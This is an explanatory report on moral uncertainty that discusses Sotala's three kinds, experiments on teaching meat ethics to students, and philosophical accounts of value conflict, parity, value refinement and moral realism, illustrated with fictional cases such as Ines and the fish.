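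De Blanc proposed a procedure in which an artificial agent finds the translation between its old model and its new one that best preserves how states of the world lead to one another. The agent then values each state in the new model based on the old states it corresponds to. This would probably work for the coins, since clumps of particles behave in the new model much as coins did in the old one. For Cameron, the procedure would pick the candidate that behaves most like the self he used to believe in, but he may reasonably doubt that this similarity in behavior is what made his future matter to him.

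### Learning more and thinking longer

A person can also change her mind without learning anything new about the world. Suppose someone refuses to eat dogs because they are clever and can suffer. She eats pork, and she knows pigs are just as clever and suffer just as much, but she has never put these thoughts together. When she does, she may give up pork, decide that dogs matter less than she supposed, or realise that her objection to eating dogs was never about suffering. Sotala's remedy for epistemic moral uncertainty, finding out more about the world, would not have helped her. But he links this kind of uncertainty to the part of coherent extrapolated volition about what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", so he seems to have intended it to cover thinking as well.

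Skyrms shows that Good's theorem can also apply to someone who is only going to think. He replaces the results of an experiment with the opinions she might end up with. The theorem still holds if she trusts the process, meaning that, on the supposition that she will end up 90% sure of something, she is 90% sure of it now, and the same goes for any other probability. People usually trust their own careful arithmetic in this way. But if someone expects to spend an evening with a brilliant salesman, learning that she will come home 90% sure she needs a new car would not make her 90% sure now, because it would mainly be evidence of his skill.

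Moral arguments can resemble either case, and it is hard to tell from the inside which one we are in. Skyrms's proof also concerns beliefs about the world, with values held fixed, so it does not show that thinking about one's basic values is worthwhile. (London and Mohseni prove a related theorem about making one's values more precise.)

### Does studying the ethics of meat change people's views?

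Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested whether an ordinary philosophy class changes what students think and do about eating meat. Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because his earlier research had found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but reported eating it about as often.

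The researchers divided 1,332 students in four large classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of farmed animals. They then discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could watch an eleven-minute video that included footage from factory farms. The other group did the same with material on giving to charity.

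About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out small snacks and drinks. In both groups, 52% of these purchases contained meat before the class. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others.

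Schwitzgebel and colleagues also sent the students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. The same share of voucher users in each group, 10%, bought a vegetarian or vegan meal. Only a third of the students used their vouchers, so this test could easily have missed an effect of the size seen in the receipts.

The study had other weaknesses. Assignment to the groups was only partly random, and every teaching assistant who taught the meat material was a vegetarian. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she wanted the effect to be real but could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups.

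*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second experiment that dealt with some of these problems. It analysed 730 students who all studied the meat material, mostly with teaching assistants who ate meat. Only half saw the video in class. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% at the start of term to 54% after the class, and the rise was about the same with and without the video. There was no comparison group for opinions this time, so some of the rise could have other causes.

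The researchers compared the students' purchases with those of 226 students from outside the three courses. Among the 113 course students with available receipts, meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, while it stayed at about 52% in the comparison group. Most of the fall came from students who had seen the video. Among the others, meat's share of the larger purchases showed no clear change, and its drop from 30% to 25% of all purchases was only just statistically significant.

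The evidence on how long such effects last is mixed. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues (2020), who taught economics students about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases but returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. But in an experiment covering more than 100,000 meals over three years, students who received information about meat and climate change cut their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a reversal.

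I think these results make it quite likely that a short class can change what some people say about a moral question and, by a smaller amount, what they do. It is much less clear that they changed because they knew more. After the first experiment, Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence had mattered most, then the video's emotional effect, and rational argument least. His co-authors gave reason a larger role. The second experiment counts somewhat against Schwitzgebel's ranking, since opinions shifted just as much without the video, and students also cut back on meat when their teaching assistants ate it. But social influence probably had some effect, because students agreed more with the case against meat when a teaching assistant told them about being vegetarian than when one admitted to eating meat.

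The link between opinions and purchases was also weak. In the first experiment, the correlation between how strongly students condemned factory-farmed meat and how much meat they bought was −0.13, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Only one student clearly seemed to have become a vegetarian. Some students may have come to believe that eating meat is wrong but kept eating it as before, while others may have bought less without changing their moral views.

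Even for the students who did change their moral views, the experiments can't show which of their values changed. Rachels's argument combines a factual claim, that meat production causes a great deal of suffering, with a moral one, that the taste of meat is not a good enough reason to cause it. A student who already cared about animals but had not known how farms treat them would have revised a derived judgement, as Vera did. Another may have known all about farms and decided for the first time that a pig's suffering matters. The researchers think most of the students had probably met some of the arguments before, so for many the class may have worked mainly by making them think about things they already knew.

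After the class in the second experiment, 46% of the students still did not agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. Some might have changed their minds if they had learned more about farms or thought about the argument longer. Others may have fully understood both and cared more about something else.

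## What remains when no further fact would settle a conflict of values?

A student who fully understands the case against factory farming may reject it because she cares more about something else, or she may be torn. Ines was torn in the last version of her story even though she could not name anything else she wanted to find out.

Sotala saw such a conflict as a power struggle within the mind, and he explained why he called it "intrinsic" in the comments under *Three kinds of moral uncertainty*. Both of Ines's values are basic, so she can't settle the conflict by asking which better serves some further purpose. No fact about the world seems to settle it either, but Sotala thought she had to settle it to make a choice.

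### Would an argument or a pill help?

One of Sotala's remedies is an argument that persuades most parts of the person. Suppose Ines's cousin wants her to refuse the fish and tells her that their grandmother gave up fish years ago and nobody minded. If that settles the matter, it does so by giving her a new fact, so her uncertainty was at least partly epistemic. If he instead persuades her by pointing out that something she already believes about dogs commits her to sparing fish, she has changed her mind by thinking longer, which Sotala seems to count as epistemic too.

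If the cousin has no new fact or inconsistency to offer, he can only insist that suffering matters more than custom. Insofar as Ines cares about suffering, she already agrees, but he has given her no reason to value custom less. His eloquence may still persuade her, but an equally eloquent uncle could have persuaded her of the opposite. Arguments therefore help most with conflicts that were not purely intrinsic. They are still worth hearing, because nobody knows in advance which conflicts those are.

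The other remedy is self-modification. Ines might be offered two pills, one that would end her concern for fish and one that would end her attachment to her family's way of life. To choose, she would have to decide which value to keep, which is the question she started with. Sotala himself noticed this difficulty. Ines can't get around it by asking which pill she would be glad to have taken, because she would probably be glad to have taken either.

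She could toss a coin to decide which value to give up. If the conflict were distressing enough, the peace of mind might be worth it, so self-modification can make sense for someone who doesn't know which value should prevail. But she would lose something she now cares about for its own sake, and the toss would give her no evidence about whether it is right to eat fish.

### Is the mind just "not finished computing"?

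One commenter thought "intrinsic" was the wrong word and suggested "not finished computing". In his experience, moral problems were almost never perfectly balanced, and one side nearly always won in the end. He supported this with drift-diffusion models, which describe how groups of neurons reach a decision.

In these models, a running tally starts between two thresholds, one for each option. It drifts towards the option with more support, while random noise pushes it back and forth. When the tally reaches a threshold, the person acts. In a simplified version, the tally starts at 0, moves up or down by one point at each step, and stops at +10 or −10. If the probability of moving up is 55%, the tally stops at +10 about 88% of the time and takes 76 steps on average. If up and down are equally likely, it takes 100 steps on average but still stops with probability one. The commenter concluded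 that a closer conflict takes longer to resolve but eventually gets resolved.

Sotala conceded part of this. He said his belief that some conflicts are unresolvable rested mostly on introspection, which he knew to be unreliable, and that he was young enough that his own conflicts might yet end. He also said the name was only meant to allow for the possibility that a conflict can't be resolved without cutting away or rewriting part of one's mind. But he pointed out that the model seems to predict only that a person will eventually act, and she could still be conflicted afterwards about whether she did the right thing.

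His example was his own job, which was to reduce the risk of human extinction. Part of him thought this was the right thing to do. He also had strong negative utilitarian intuitions, which implied that the end of all life would be good in the long run because it would end suffering. He worried that his work was a waste of time, though he didn't think it was actively unethical, partly because he thought humanity would probably die out whatever he did. The conflict kept reducing his motivation, and he expected to feel guilty about leaving the work if he changed jobs.

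Sotala's reply seems right. He had chosen a job and was doing it, so any tally in his brain had reached a threshold, but he was still torn. The model also gives a reason to separate acting from resolving a conflict. When the two sides have equal support, noise alone determines which threshold the tally reaches, and a second run could easily end at the other. Finishing the computation would then produce an action without showing which value matters more. Similarly, in the kidney studies, the same people chose different patients on different days when the case was close.

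### Choosing without ranking one's values

Sotala's reply also undermines his own claim that people have to answer these questions in order to choose. The philosopher Isaac Levi had already rejected that claim in *Hard Choices* (1986), where he argues that people often have to act before they have balanced their values against one another, and that doing so can be rational. The usual theory assumes that a rational person has a single ranking of her options and picks the top one, whereas Levi requires only that her choice be "admissible".

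*Choice and Foreknowledge*, a chapter of the book, outlines the rule. A person's commitments rule out some ways of evaluating her options and leave others permissible. An option is admissible if it is best on at least one permissible evaluation. In the version London and Mohseni describe, she considers every weighted average of her values.

Suppose Ines scores her options from 0 to 10 on each value. Eating the fish scores 0 for animals and 10 for her family, and refusing it scores 10 and 0. As a compromise, she could eat fish only on Sundays, which scores 4 on both. If she weights the values equally, the first two options are worth 5 each and the compromise is worth 4. If she gives either value more weight, one of the first two is worth more than 5. The compromise is never best, so it is inadmissible, even though neither of the other options beats it on both values. If the compromise scored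 6 on both, it would be best whenever the weight on animals was between 40% and 60%, and she could rationally choose it.

When several options are admissible, Levi lets the person narrow them down with secondary values. Ines might prefer the option that is easiest to reverse, but she would still not have decided how much a fish's pain counts against a family meal.

According to London and Mohseni, Levi gives two reasons why a conflict of values may be unresolved. The person may not have had time to reconcile her values, or there may be no uniquely right trade-off between them. London and Mohseni add that some moral theories forbid the trade-off. Kantian theories, for example, hold that treating rational agents as having a price violates their dignity, so a Kantian might refuse to weigh a life against money even if she could.

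Levi thinks inquiry can often reduce a conflict but can't always eliminate it. In the last chapter of *Hard Choices*, he draws on the philosopher John Dewey to argue that attempts to replace many values with a single standard are fruitless and come from a wish for certainty. This position is more comfortable than Sotala's, because Ines can sit down to dinner without first overcoming part of herself. But it gives her little guidance, since eating and refusing are both admissible.

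### Could the two options simply be tied?

The commenter who preferred "not finished computing" assumed that an unresolvable conflict would have to be perfectly balanced. A well-known argument in philosophy suggests that this is a mistake. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls it the small-improvement argument and credits it to Ronald de Sousa. One of her examples is a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher. The argument has four steps:

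1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary is better than the same career without it.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one of them would also be better than the other, so the improved legal career would be better than the philosophical one. Step 3 denies this, so the original careers were not equally good.

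It follows that neither career is better and that they are not equally good. The premises are judgements about a particular pair of careers. Someone who would happily switch to law for another $1,000 should reject the third premise, but many people would not switch.

Ines can use the same test. Suppose her brothers offer to throw one small fish back into the sea whenever she eats with them. If her reasons for eating and refusing were exactly balanced, this offer should make her choose to eat. But she would probably welcome the offer and remain just as torn. If so, her conflict is not a tie, and it doesn't depend on the unlikely coincidence of her reasons balancing exactly.

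Levi's theory can explain this pattern. Every permissible evaluation that gives money some weight ranks the better-paid legal career above the original one. But some permissible evaluations still rank philosophy first, so philosophy and the better-paid legal career both remain admissible.

### Could she just not know which is better?

The main rival explanation is that one of the careers is better or they are equally good, but the person choosing doesn't know which. If she is very unsure how good each career would be, she won't expect $1,000 to settle the question. Chang considers this a simple but powerful objection and thinks earlier defenders of the argument had not answered it adequately.

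Ignorance explains why someone can't say which career is better, but it doesn't explain so well why she can't choose. If she had a definite best guess about how good each career would be, she could choose by comparing the two guesses. If they were equal, the extra $1,000 would make her prefer the career that offered it, and if they were unequal, she would have had a preference before the pay rise. To explain why she is torn both before and after it, defenders of the ignorance reading have to add that she doesn't have a definite best guess either.

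Chang's own reply starts with an example about taste. Suppose you try a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first, but still not better than the coffee. You know everything relevant, because the question is only how the drinks taste to you. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that your memory of the coffee may be fading by the time you taste the tea. Chang therefore offers a second example, in which you compare two dresses that you can see at the same time.

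Chang also considers a case in which nobody has this kind of authority. A philosophy department must decide which of two candidates, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her writing. The committee reads everything, argues about it at length, collects opinions from around the world and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang says the members have positive evidence for this conclusion and are not just reporting that they failed to find a winner. Anyone who insists they are wrong has to explain why careful people so often make the same mistake.

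The coffee and tea example is convincing, but its point is harder to extend to Ines. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, there may be one about fish and families that she doesn't know, and careful reflection might not reveal it. If there are no such truths, she may still not know her own values. People can usually tell which of two drinks they are enjoying more, but they have much less insight into what they care about most, which is why descriptive uncertainty exists. So Ines may sincerely report a deep conflict when one of her values is stronger.

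Another explanation is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so borderline cases may have no definite answer. Chang has since agreed that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, and she relies on further arguments to rule vagueness out. In *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017), she objects that if it were indeterminate what someone should do, they could always settle the matter arbitrarily, yet few people would choose a career or a spouse that way.

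### Options that are on a par

Other philosophers have concluded from the small-improvement argument that some options can't be compared at all. Chang disagrees, using the example of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Suppose neither was more creative than the other, and they weren't equally creative either. Imagine a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, who is very bad. Each sculptor is slightly worse than the one before in one respect and otherwise the same. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so we can compare those two. A slight change in one respect surely can't turn a pair we can compare into a pair we can't. If we go back up the line one sculptor at a time, we find that we can compare Mozart with Michelangelo too.

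This resembles the old argument that a man with a full head of hair must be bald because a single hair never makes the difference. Chang acknowledges the resemblance and uses the last stage of her argument to show that it is misleading. If she is right, two options can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Options on a par differ in value, but the difference favours neither. The table gives her account of these differences and the response she thinks each calls for.

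| How the options compare | Does the difference favour one of them? | Is the difference zero? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | No | Choose it |
| They are equally good | No | Yes | Pick either, for example by tossing a coin |
| They are on a par | No | No | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| They are incomparable | There is no difference in value, not even zero | | Choose without the guidance of reason |

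In Chang's sense, a person commits to an option by putting her will behind some feature of it. Chang thinks this creates a new reason, which may make that option the one the person has most reason to choose. A person drifts if she takes an option without committing to it, perhaps because it is the safest or would please her parents. Chang considers drifting rational too.

Ines might commit to her family's way of life. This would tip the balance, as Sotala wanted, but she would not have to get rid of her concern for fish or know beforehand which value ought to win. So it seems better than either pill. However, Chang allows that people can withdraw a commitment a moment later, and it is hard to see how much weight a reason created by commitment can have if the person can cancel it at will. Commitment is also supposed to create reasons only when the other reasons are on a par. If Ines just doesn't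 know which option is better, she may commit to the worse one without noticing.

Repeated choices can also leave someone worse off. Chang finds that lemon sorbet can be on a par with apple pie, both with and without whipped cream. Someone could therefore swap her pie with cream for sorbet, then the sorbet for plain pie. Neither swap looks like a mistake, but she has lost the cream. Levi's rule permits the same two swaps if she applies it to each separately. She can avoid the loss by remembering what she has already given up, so this is a reason for care rather than a refutation.

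Commitment is harder when many people must choose together. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) apply parity to disputes about what makes a system such as face recognition safe. They argue that its developers should give the people affected ways to dissent.

### The arborist and the baker

So far Ines's options have been fixed, but she might do better by looking at them more closely. London and Mohseni illustrate this with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. At first they see two options, dividing the orange or fighting over it, and whatever one gains the other loses. When they talk, they learn that the arborist mainly wants the seeds to grow more trees and the baker mainly wants the rind for her pastries. If he takes the seeds and she takes the rind, both do better than with half an orange each.

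London and Mohseni call this value refinement, making one's options and one's valuation of them more precise before choosing. They prove a theorem about its worth for a single person who starts with an act at least as good as any other she can see. She then distinguishes two versions of that act, assigns a value to each, and may choose either version or one of her other acts.

The main assumption is a reflection principle. It requires the value she gives the act now to equal the value she expects it to have after she has thought about it:

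value of the act now = expected value of [q × value of version 1 + (1 − q) × value of version 2]

Here q is the probability that she would end up doing version 1 if she did the act. The principle excludes someone who expects further thought to make the act look better, or worse, than it does now. She must also think the two versions might differ in value, and each version must have a nonzero probability. The argument also assumes that thinking takes no time or effort. Under these assumptions, the expected value of her best option after refinement is strictly higher than the value of her best option before it.

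As a simplified case, suppose Rosa is free on Sunday and can either visit her mother or stay at home and read. She values both at 5. She then realises that the visit could go two ways. They could take a walk, which would be worth 8, or stay in and discuss the inheritance, which would be worth 2. If she just turned up, each would be equally likely, so the visit would still be worth 5. But now she can suggest a walk as soon as she arrives, so her best option is worth 8.

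Rosa would not know beforehand what she would find. Suppose she thought there was a one-in-three chance of finding versions worth 8 and 2, and that otherwise both would be worth 5. Thinking about the visit would then be worth 1 to her on average, because she would have a one-in-three chance of gaining 3. The general proof works the same way. The larger of two different numbers is always greater than any average that gives weight to both, and by the reflection principle, the expected value of that average is the value she started with.

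This resembles Good's theorem that free information can't lower the expected value of a decision. The gain here is strictly positive because London and Mohseni assume some chance that Rosa will find a difference she can use. She must also be able to choose between the versions. If her mother always decided how they spent the afternoon, Rosa would gain nothing by distinguishing the walk from the discussion.

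London and Mohseni also consider the case where thinking has a cost. If each round of refinement is expected to gain less than the one before, a person should continue only while the next expected gain is at least equal to the cost. If successive rounds are expected to gain 3, 1 and 0.3, and each costs 0.5, she should stop after two.

### When every finer description brings the conflict back

The theorem about a single person begins with one number for each act. Rosa has already weighed her mother's company against her reading and arrived at 5 for both acts. Ines can't do this, because she doesn't know how to weigh fish against family. London and Mohseni have a separate theorem for her situation, in which each act is better by a different value.

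Suppose she divides "refusing the fish" into two options, staying at home and bringing a vegetable stew to dinner. She may realise that her absence would hurt her family, but that they don't mind what she eats and would enjoy the stew. Bringing the stew would then be better than eating the fish by both of her values, and she could choose it without deciding how much weight to give either.

According to the theorem, refinement has a probability above zero of revealing an option like this. London and Mohseni derive this by assuming that the person already gives some probability to finding one. They consider the assumption mild, since it fails only if she is certain that no such option exists. But a chance of one in a million would satisfy it, so the theorem gives Ines little reason to expect to find her stew. London and Mohseni acknowledge that refinement may add options without resolving the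 dilemma.

This approach might partly resolve Sotala's conflict about his job. He could look for work that would help humanity survive and reduce the suffering in whatever future it has. But a strict negative utilitarian would still prefer no future to one with any suffering in it, and no change to Sotala's job would remove that disagreement.

For Ines, the conflict could return every time she described her options more finely. Suppose her father is happier the more she eats of the fish her brothers caught. A half portion scores 5 for animals and 5 for family. She divides this option into a slightly smaller portion, which scores 7 and 3, and a slightly larger one, which scores 3 and 7. The two versions average 5 on each value, as the reflection principle requires, but neither is better on both. If she divides the smaller portion again, she gets 8 and 2 or 6 and 4, so she still loses a point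 for family with every point she gains for animals.

Ines now has more options, but she is still torn between them. Someone who gave animals three-quarters of the weight would benefit, because the 7 and 3 portion would be worth 6 to them instead of 5. But Ines can't use this because she doesn't know her weights. London and Mohseni note a similar limit for conflicts between two people. Their results don't hold if the players are sure that one's gain will always be the other's loss, as in chess.

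London and Mohseni consider people who specify more precisely what they already endorse, so their theorem doesn't cover experiences that change what a person cares about, such as Vera's year with the growers.

The reflection principle can fail even without such a change. Ines is hungry and fond of her brothers, and she may know from experience that when she thinks hard about dinner, she tends to find an excuse to eat it. If so, she expects eating the fish to seem better after an evening's reflection than it does now, and the theorem no longer guarantees that reflecting would be worthwhile.

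## Do the three kinds hold up, with or without moral facts?

Ines might worry that her excuses for eating fish are leading her away from the right answer. That worry makes sense only if there is a right answer, and Sotala doesn't say whether there is one.

One of the first commenters on *Three kinds of moral uncertainty* asked whether doubt about which moral theory is true counts as epistemic or intrinsic, a question that arises from this gap. The commenter also thought that Sotala assumed the view of ethics that Yudkowsky had made dominant on LessWrong, especially in describing intrinsic uncertainty. People with a different view might not recognise their own doubts in Sotala's list. Whether the list covers those doubts depends on what they think moral judgements are about.

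### If there is a moral truth about fish

Suppose moral realism is true, and there is a fact about how much a fish's pain counts against a family's way of life. In the last version of her story, Ines knows all about fish and all about her brothers but doesn't know this fact. Learning it would end her doubt about whether it is right to eat fish. So her uncertainty is a kind of ignorance, even though it feels like a conflict.

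If Ines learned that eating fish is wrong, she might still feel torn, because she would still love the family meals and dread refusing them. The power struggle that Sotala describes would then continue after her uncertainty had ended. A realist can accept his description of what happens in her mind, but has to deny that her moral uncertainty consists of that struggle.

Realism also doesn't guarantee that every conflict has a better option. Eating and refusing might be on a par, in Chang's sense. Someone who knew every moral truth would then know that neither option is better. So a realist can believe in some intrinsic conflicts, though probably far fewer than people feel.

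Ignorance of a moral fact may not be the same as Sotala's epistemic uncertainty. His remedy for epistemic uncertainty is to find out more about the world, and it is unclear where in the world Ines should look. Sepielli illustrates the difference with an asteroid that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting the Earth in 20 years. We should obviously spend a million dollars on a device to deflect it, and few people would object to the probability. Many more would object to the claim that utilitarianism has a 35% chance of being true. If there are basic moral truths, they don't depend on how events turn out, so on several standard interpretations of probability they can only have a probability of one or zero.

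Sepielli thinks 35% has to be more than someone's level of confidence, because a Nazi's great confidence in his moral views doesn't excuse what he did. It seems to matter how reasonable the confidence is, not just how strong it is.

Sepielli therefore distinguishes between reporting a degree of belief and expressing it. "I am 70% confident that it will rain" is a report about the speaker, and it is true if she is that confident. "It will probably rain" expresses her confidence, but it is about the weather, and her confidence doesn't make it true. He thinks claims about the probability of a moral view can work the same way.

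His example is the claim that you ought to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. One reason to reject it is the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. If that doctrine is false, the claim becomes more probable but not certain, because pushing could be wrong for some other reason.

This gives a realist a better account of Jo's small probability that killing the deer matters morally, but Sepielli admits it leaves a problem. We give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads because we leave out facts we can't access, such as its microscopic structure. Many philosophers think we can know moral truths by thought alone. If so, they all seem equally available, and we have no obvious reason to leave any out. Sepielli suggests that some moral knowledge is harder to acquire than the rest, which seems plausible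 but requires an account of how people acquire it.

A realist should probably add uncertainty about the moral truth to Sotala's list as a fourth kind. Ines could not learn the moral truth from an accurate description of her values or from more facts about fish. She could learn it only through moral reasoning, if at all.

The original kinds would still matter. *Value uncertainty* points out that moral philosophers, including realists, use people's intuitions as evidence. If Ines's disgust on the quay comes from the blood and the smell, it is poor evidence about whether fish matter morally, so she has reason to find out what she is responding to.

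### Can someone be unsure what is right but sure that there is an answer?

Lukas Gloor doubts that a realist can be confident that such an answer exists while being unsure what it is. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last post in his series defending anti-realism, he builds on his earlier argument that moral uncertainty and confident moral realism don't go together. By realism he means the view that moral truths don't depend on the speaker and settle even disputed questions, such as the value of creating new people.

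On a realist view, someone who is unsure what is right sees moral reality unclearly. Gloor argues that she therefore can't be sure it exists, and concludes that anyone who is morally uncertain should either be an anti-realist or give anti-realism substantial credence.

A realist could answer that some moral truths are clear, such as that torturing innocent children is wrong. Gloor thinks this doesn't help with disputed questions. Nearly everyone condemns torturing children, but that is no evidence that there is also a truth about exactly how much a fish's pain weighs against a family meal.

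Another answer is that we can often tell that something exists before we can tell what it is. Someone who glimpses a big grey animal behind the bushes may not know whether it is a rhino or an elephant, but she knows it is one or the other. Gloor replies that chemistry and mathematics have agreed methods for settling their questions, and ethics does not. He imagines a prehistoric person who has the idea of "counting and things related to it". He thinks there is no correct answer to whether that idea already included fractions or imaginary numbers, because it was not definite enough. Our idea of doing good may be indefinite in the same way.

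The argument fails as a general principle. Nobody knows the 10^100th digit of pi, but we can be sure it exists because we know what determines it. Someone could be equally sure that every moral question has an answer if she had a convincing theory of what makes moral claims true. Gloor's challenge is best understood as a demand for that theory. Since philosophers disagree about whether there is one, his argument gives realists a good reason to be less confident. It doesn't show that they are wrong, and Gloor relies on other arguments for that.

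So Ines can't assume that she is missing a moral fact. There may be no moral facts, so she also has to ask what her doubt would be about in that case.

### Three replacements for "moral uncertainty"

Gloor proposes to replace the term, where precision helps, with three narrower concepts.

The first is uncertainty about one's idealized values, the values one would hold if one were "perfectly wise and informed". Ines can be right or wrong about these even if there are no moral truths. She may also decide to defer to them, giving less authority to what she is inclined to value now. Gloor considers deferring a robust strategy for someone unsure about realism. A wise and informed person has the best chance of finding any moral truths there are, and even if there are none, Ines still has reason to care what she would think after reflection.

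The second concept is under-defined values. Suppose Ines could reflect under ideal conditions a hundred times, with small differences such as the order in which she heard the arguments. If she decided against eating fish every time, there would be a fact about what she would conclude, and her present uncertainty would be ignorance of that fact, however torn she felt. If she decided against it fifty times and for it fifty times, there would be no such fact, and her values would be under-defined. They would also be under-defined if she ended every attempt undecided. Gloor treats this as a matter of degree, so a result of 95 to 5 would make her values only slightly under-defined.

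Someone who thinks value depends on idealized attitudes can therefore reply to the commenter that doubt about what is right is epistemic when reflection has a definite outcome and intrinsic when it does not. On this view, intrinsic uncertainty is rarer than it seems to the person who is uncertain. Ines may be unable to name any fact that would settle her conflict, but she could easily overlook a fact about where her own reflection would end.

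Gloor doubts that idealized values are entirely there to be discovered. He thinks people can make a notion like altruism precise in several equally defensible ways, and that they partly create their values by forming convictions. To the extent that they do, Ines could not learn which convictions to form even from a perfect forecast of her reflection.

His third concept is metaethical uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether moral realism is true. Some people respond to it with a wager. Suppose Ines gave realism a 10% chance and believed that nothing she did would matter unless it was true. She could then ignore the other 90%, because nothing would be at stake if realism were false. But the wager fails if she cares about fish and her family either way. Gloor thinks the wager begs the question when it is a bet on moral facts that we can't explain in any other terms. He has more sympathy for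 a bet on moral facts that are part of the natural world, though he thinks it applies only to people who don't already have moral convictions.

These concepts are clearer than "moral uncertainty", but none of them covers Ines's uncertainty about what she values now. Gloor is interested in where Ines's reflection would end, and her present values are only its starting point. But to decide what to eat tonight, she needs to know what she values now.

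### If moral judgements are not beliefs

So far, this report has treated moral uncertainty as uncertainty about some fact, whether about morality or about the person. Non-cognitivists think that a moral judgement is an attitude, such as a desire, an emotion or an intention, rather than a belief, and that it can't be true or false. On this view, it is hard to say what Ines could be uncertain of.

The philosopher Michael Smith turned this into an objection in 2002. He argued that attitudes of this kind lack the structure to represent both how strong a moral judgement is and how certain the person is of it, according to *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (Theisen, 2024), a psychology dissertation from Heidelberg University.

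Ines may be almost certain that arriving late for dinner is slightly wrong, but only half sure that killing a fish is very wrong. Certainty and importance therefore vary separately, and so does stability, since she may have been half sure about the fish for ten years or only since this morning. A desire varies in strength and in how long it lasts. If its strength represents importance and its duration represents stability, nothing is left to represent certainty.

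Some non-cognitivists respond by adding an ordinary belief to their account. Ines might be firmly against cruelty but unsure whether eating fish is cruel, and a belief about this can come in degrees. However, she may also be sure that eating fish is cruel but unsure whether cruelty to fish matters. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson developed Smith's objection against such proposals, and in 2017 they applied it to certainty about fundamental moral judgements.

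Sepielli answered Smith in 2012 by proposing attitudes towards other attitudes. For example, Ines might be mildly in favour of blaming people harshly for eating fish. The harshness of the blame would represent how wrong she thinks eating fish is, and the mildness of her support would represent her low certainty. This provides the missing structure, but someone could also be only mildly in favour of harsh blame because she dislikes blaming people, even if she has no doubt that they acted wrongly. Theisen notes that critics have raised several concerns about such accounts.

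Nicholas Makins makes a simpler proposal in a 2021 paper, which Theisen also summarises. Makins points out that attitudes vary in their internal consistency as well as in strength and stability. In the trolley case, someone may want both to save as many lives as possible and to avoid killing anyone. On this proposal, what we call her moral uncertainty is her ambivalence between these desires.

If Makins is right, the answer to the commenter's question is the opposite of the one a realist would give. Moral uncertainty is then basically intrinsic uncertainty, and other doubts are about ordinary facts. We would still need to distinguish a person who is torn from one who has settled on a compromise. Ines might eat fish only on Sundays because she is confident that this is best, or she might do so while feeling pulled both ways. Theisen notes that Robinson and Steele's related account, which treats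 moral uncertainty as a problem of pursuing several objectives at once, doesn't separate these cases in its simplest form.

Sotala's descriptive and epistemic kinds depend much less on whether there are moral facts. Whatever moral judgements are, there are facts about which attitudes Ines has now and about how she would respond to learning that fish feel pain.

### How a doubt feels and what lies beneath it

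Ines may be wrong about which kind of uncertainty she has. Another commenter on Sotala's post asked whether he meant to classify moral problems themselves or what they feel like. People can feel morally certain yet change their minds when they see strong evidence. They can feel a deep conflict that one more piece of information would resolve. They can also believe they only need a better description of their values when those values conflict.

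The commenter proposed two lists, one for conscious feelings and one for the states beneath them. Both include certainty, conflict, a need for more information and a "basic" uncertainty. Someone with the basic kind feels that she doesn't know how to tackle the problem at all, or has no answer in mind. Only the list of feelings includes descriptive uncertainty, because the commenter thought that uncertainty about how to describe one's values belongs to the person, not to the values themselves. Sotala replied that the extended scheme could very possibly be useful.

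The separation explains why asking Ines how she feels doesn't settle which kind of uncertainty she has. But the commenter may have been too quick to remove descriptive uncertainty from the underlying list. If Ines constructs some of her values while she is choosing, there may be nothing definite yet for a description to match. Her difficulty describing them would then come partly from the values themselves, not only from poor introspection.

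MichaelA's classification in *Value uncertainty* partly overlaps with these three kinds. It concerns uncertainty about what a person values, so people who reject objective moral facts can use it. It has four categories, which also overlap with each other. Present value uncertainty is uncertainty about a person's current values, either for an observer trying to infer them from her behaviour, as with Petra, or for the person herself as she tries to work them out.

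Informational value uncertainty is about what someone would value with better knowledge, as in the case of Betty and the octopuses. Idealised value uncertainty is about what she would value after a fuller process of learning and reflection. The fourth category, predictive value uncertainty, is about what she will value later. Her values may change because she gets better information, but also because she believes something false about immigrants, copies high-status people or grows old. Sotala's second question, whether we would reconsider our values if we knew more, does not cover the last three causes. They matter for long-term plans, which may depend on what she will want even if she would not call the change an improvement.

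MichaelA distinguishes value conflict from moral uncertainty. Dana values both welfare and rights, and if she knows this, she is not uncertain about her values. This correction is useful because it changes how she should weigh them. Methods for acting under moral uncertainty usually weight a theory by how probable the person thinks it is. MichaelA suggests that Dana could use similar methods but weight each value by how important it feels to her. A good argument might show that a 30% credence in a theory of rights was too high, but if rights make up 30% of what she cares about, there may be no mistake to correct.

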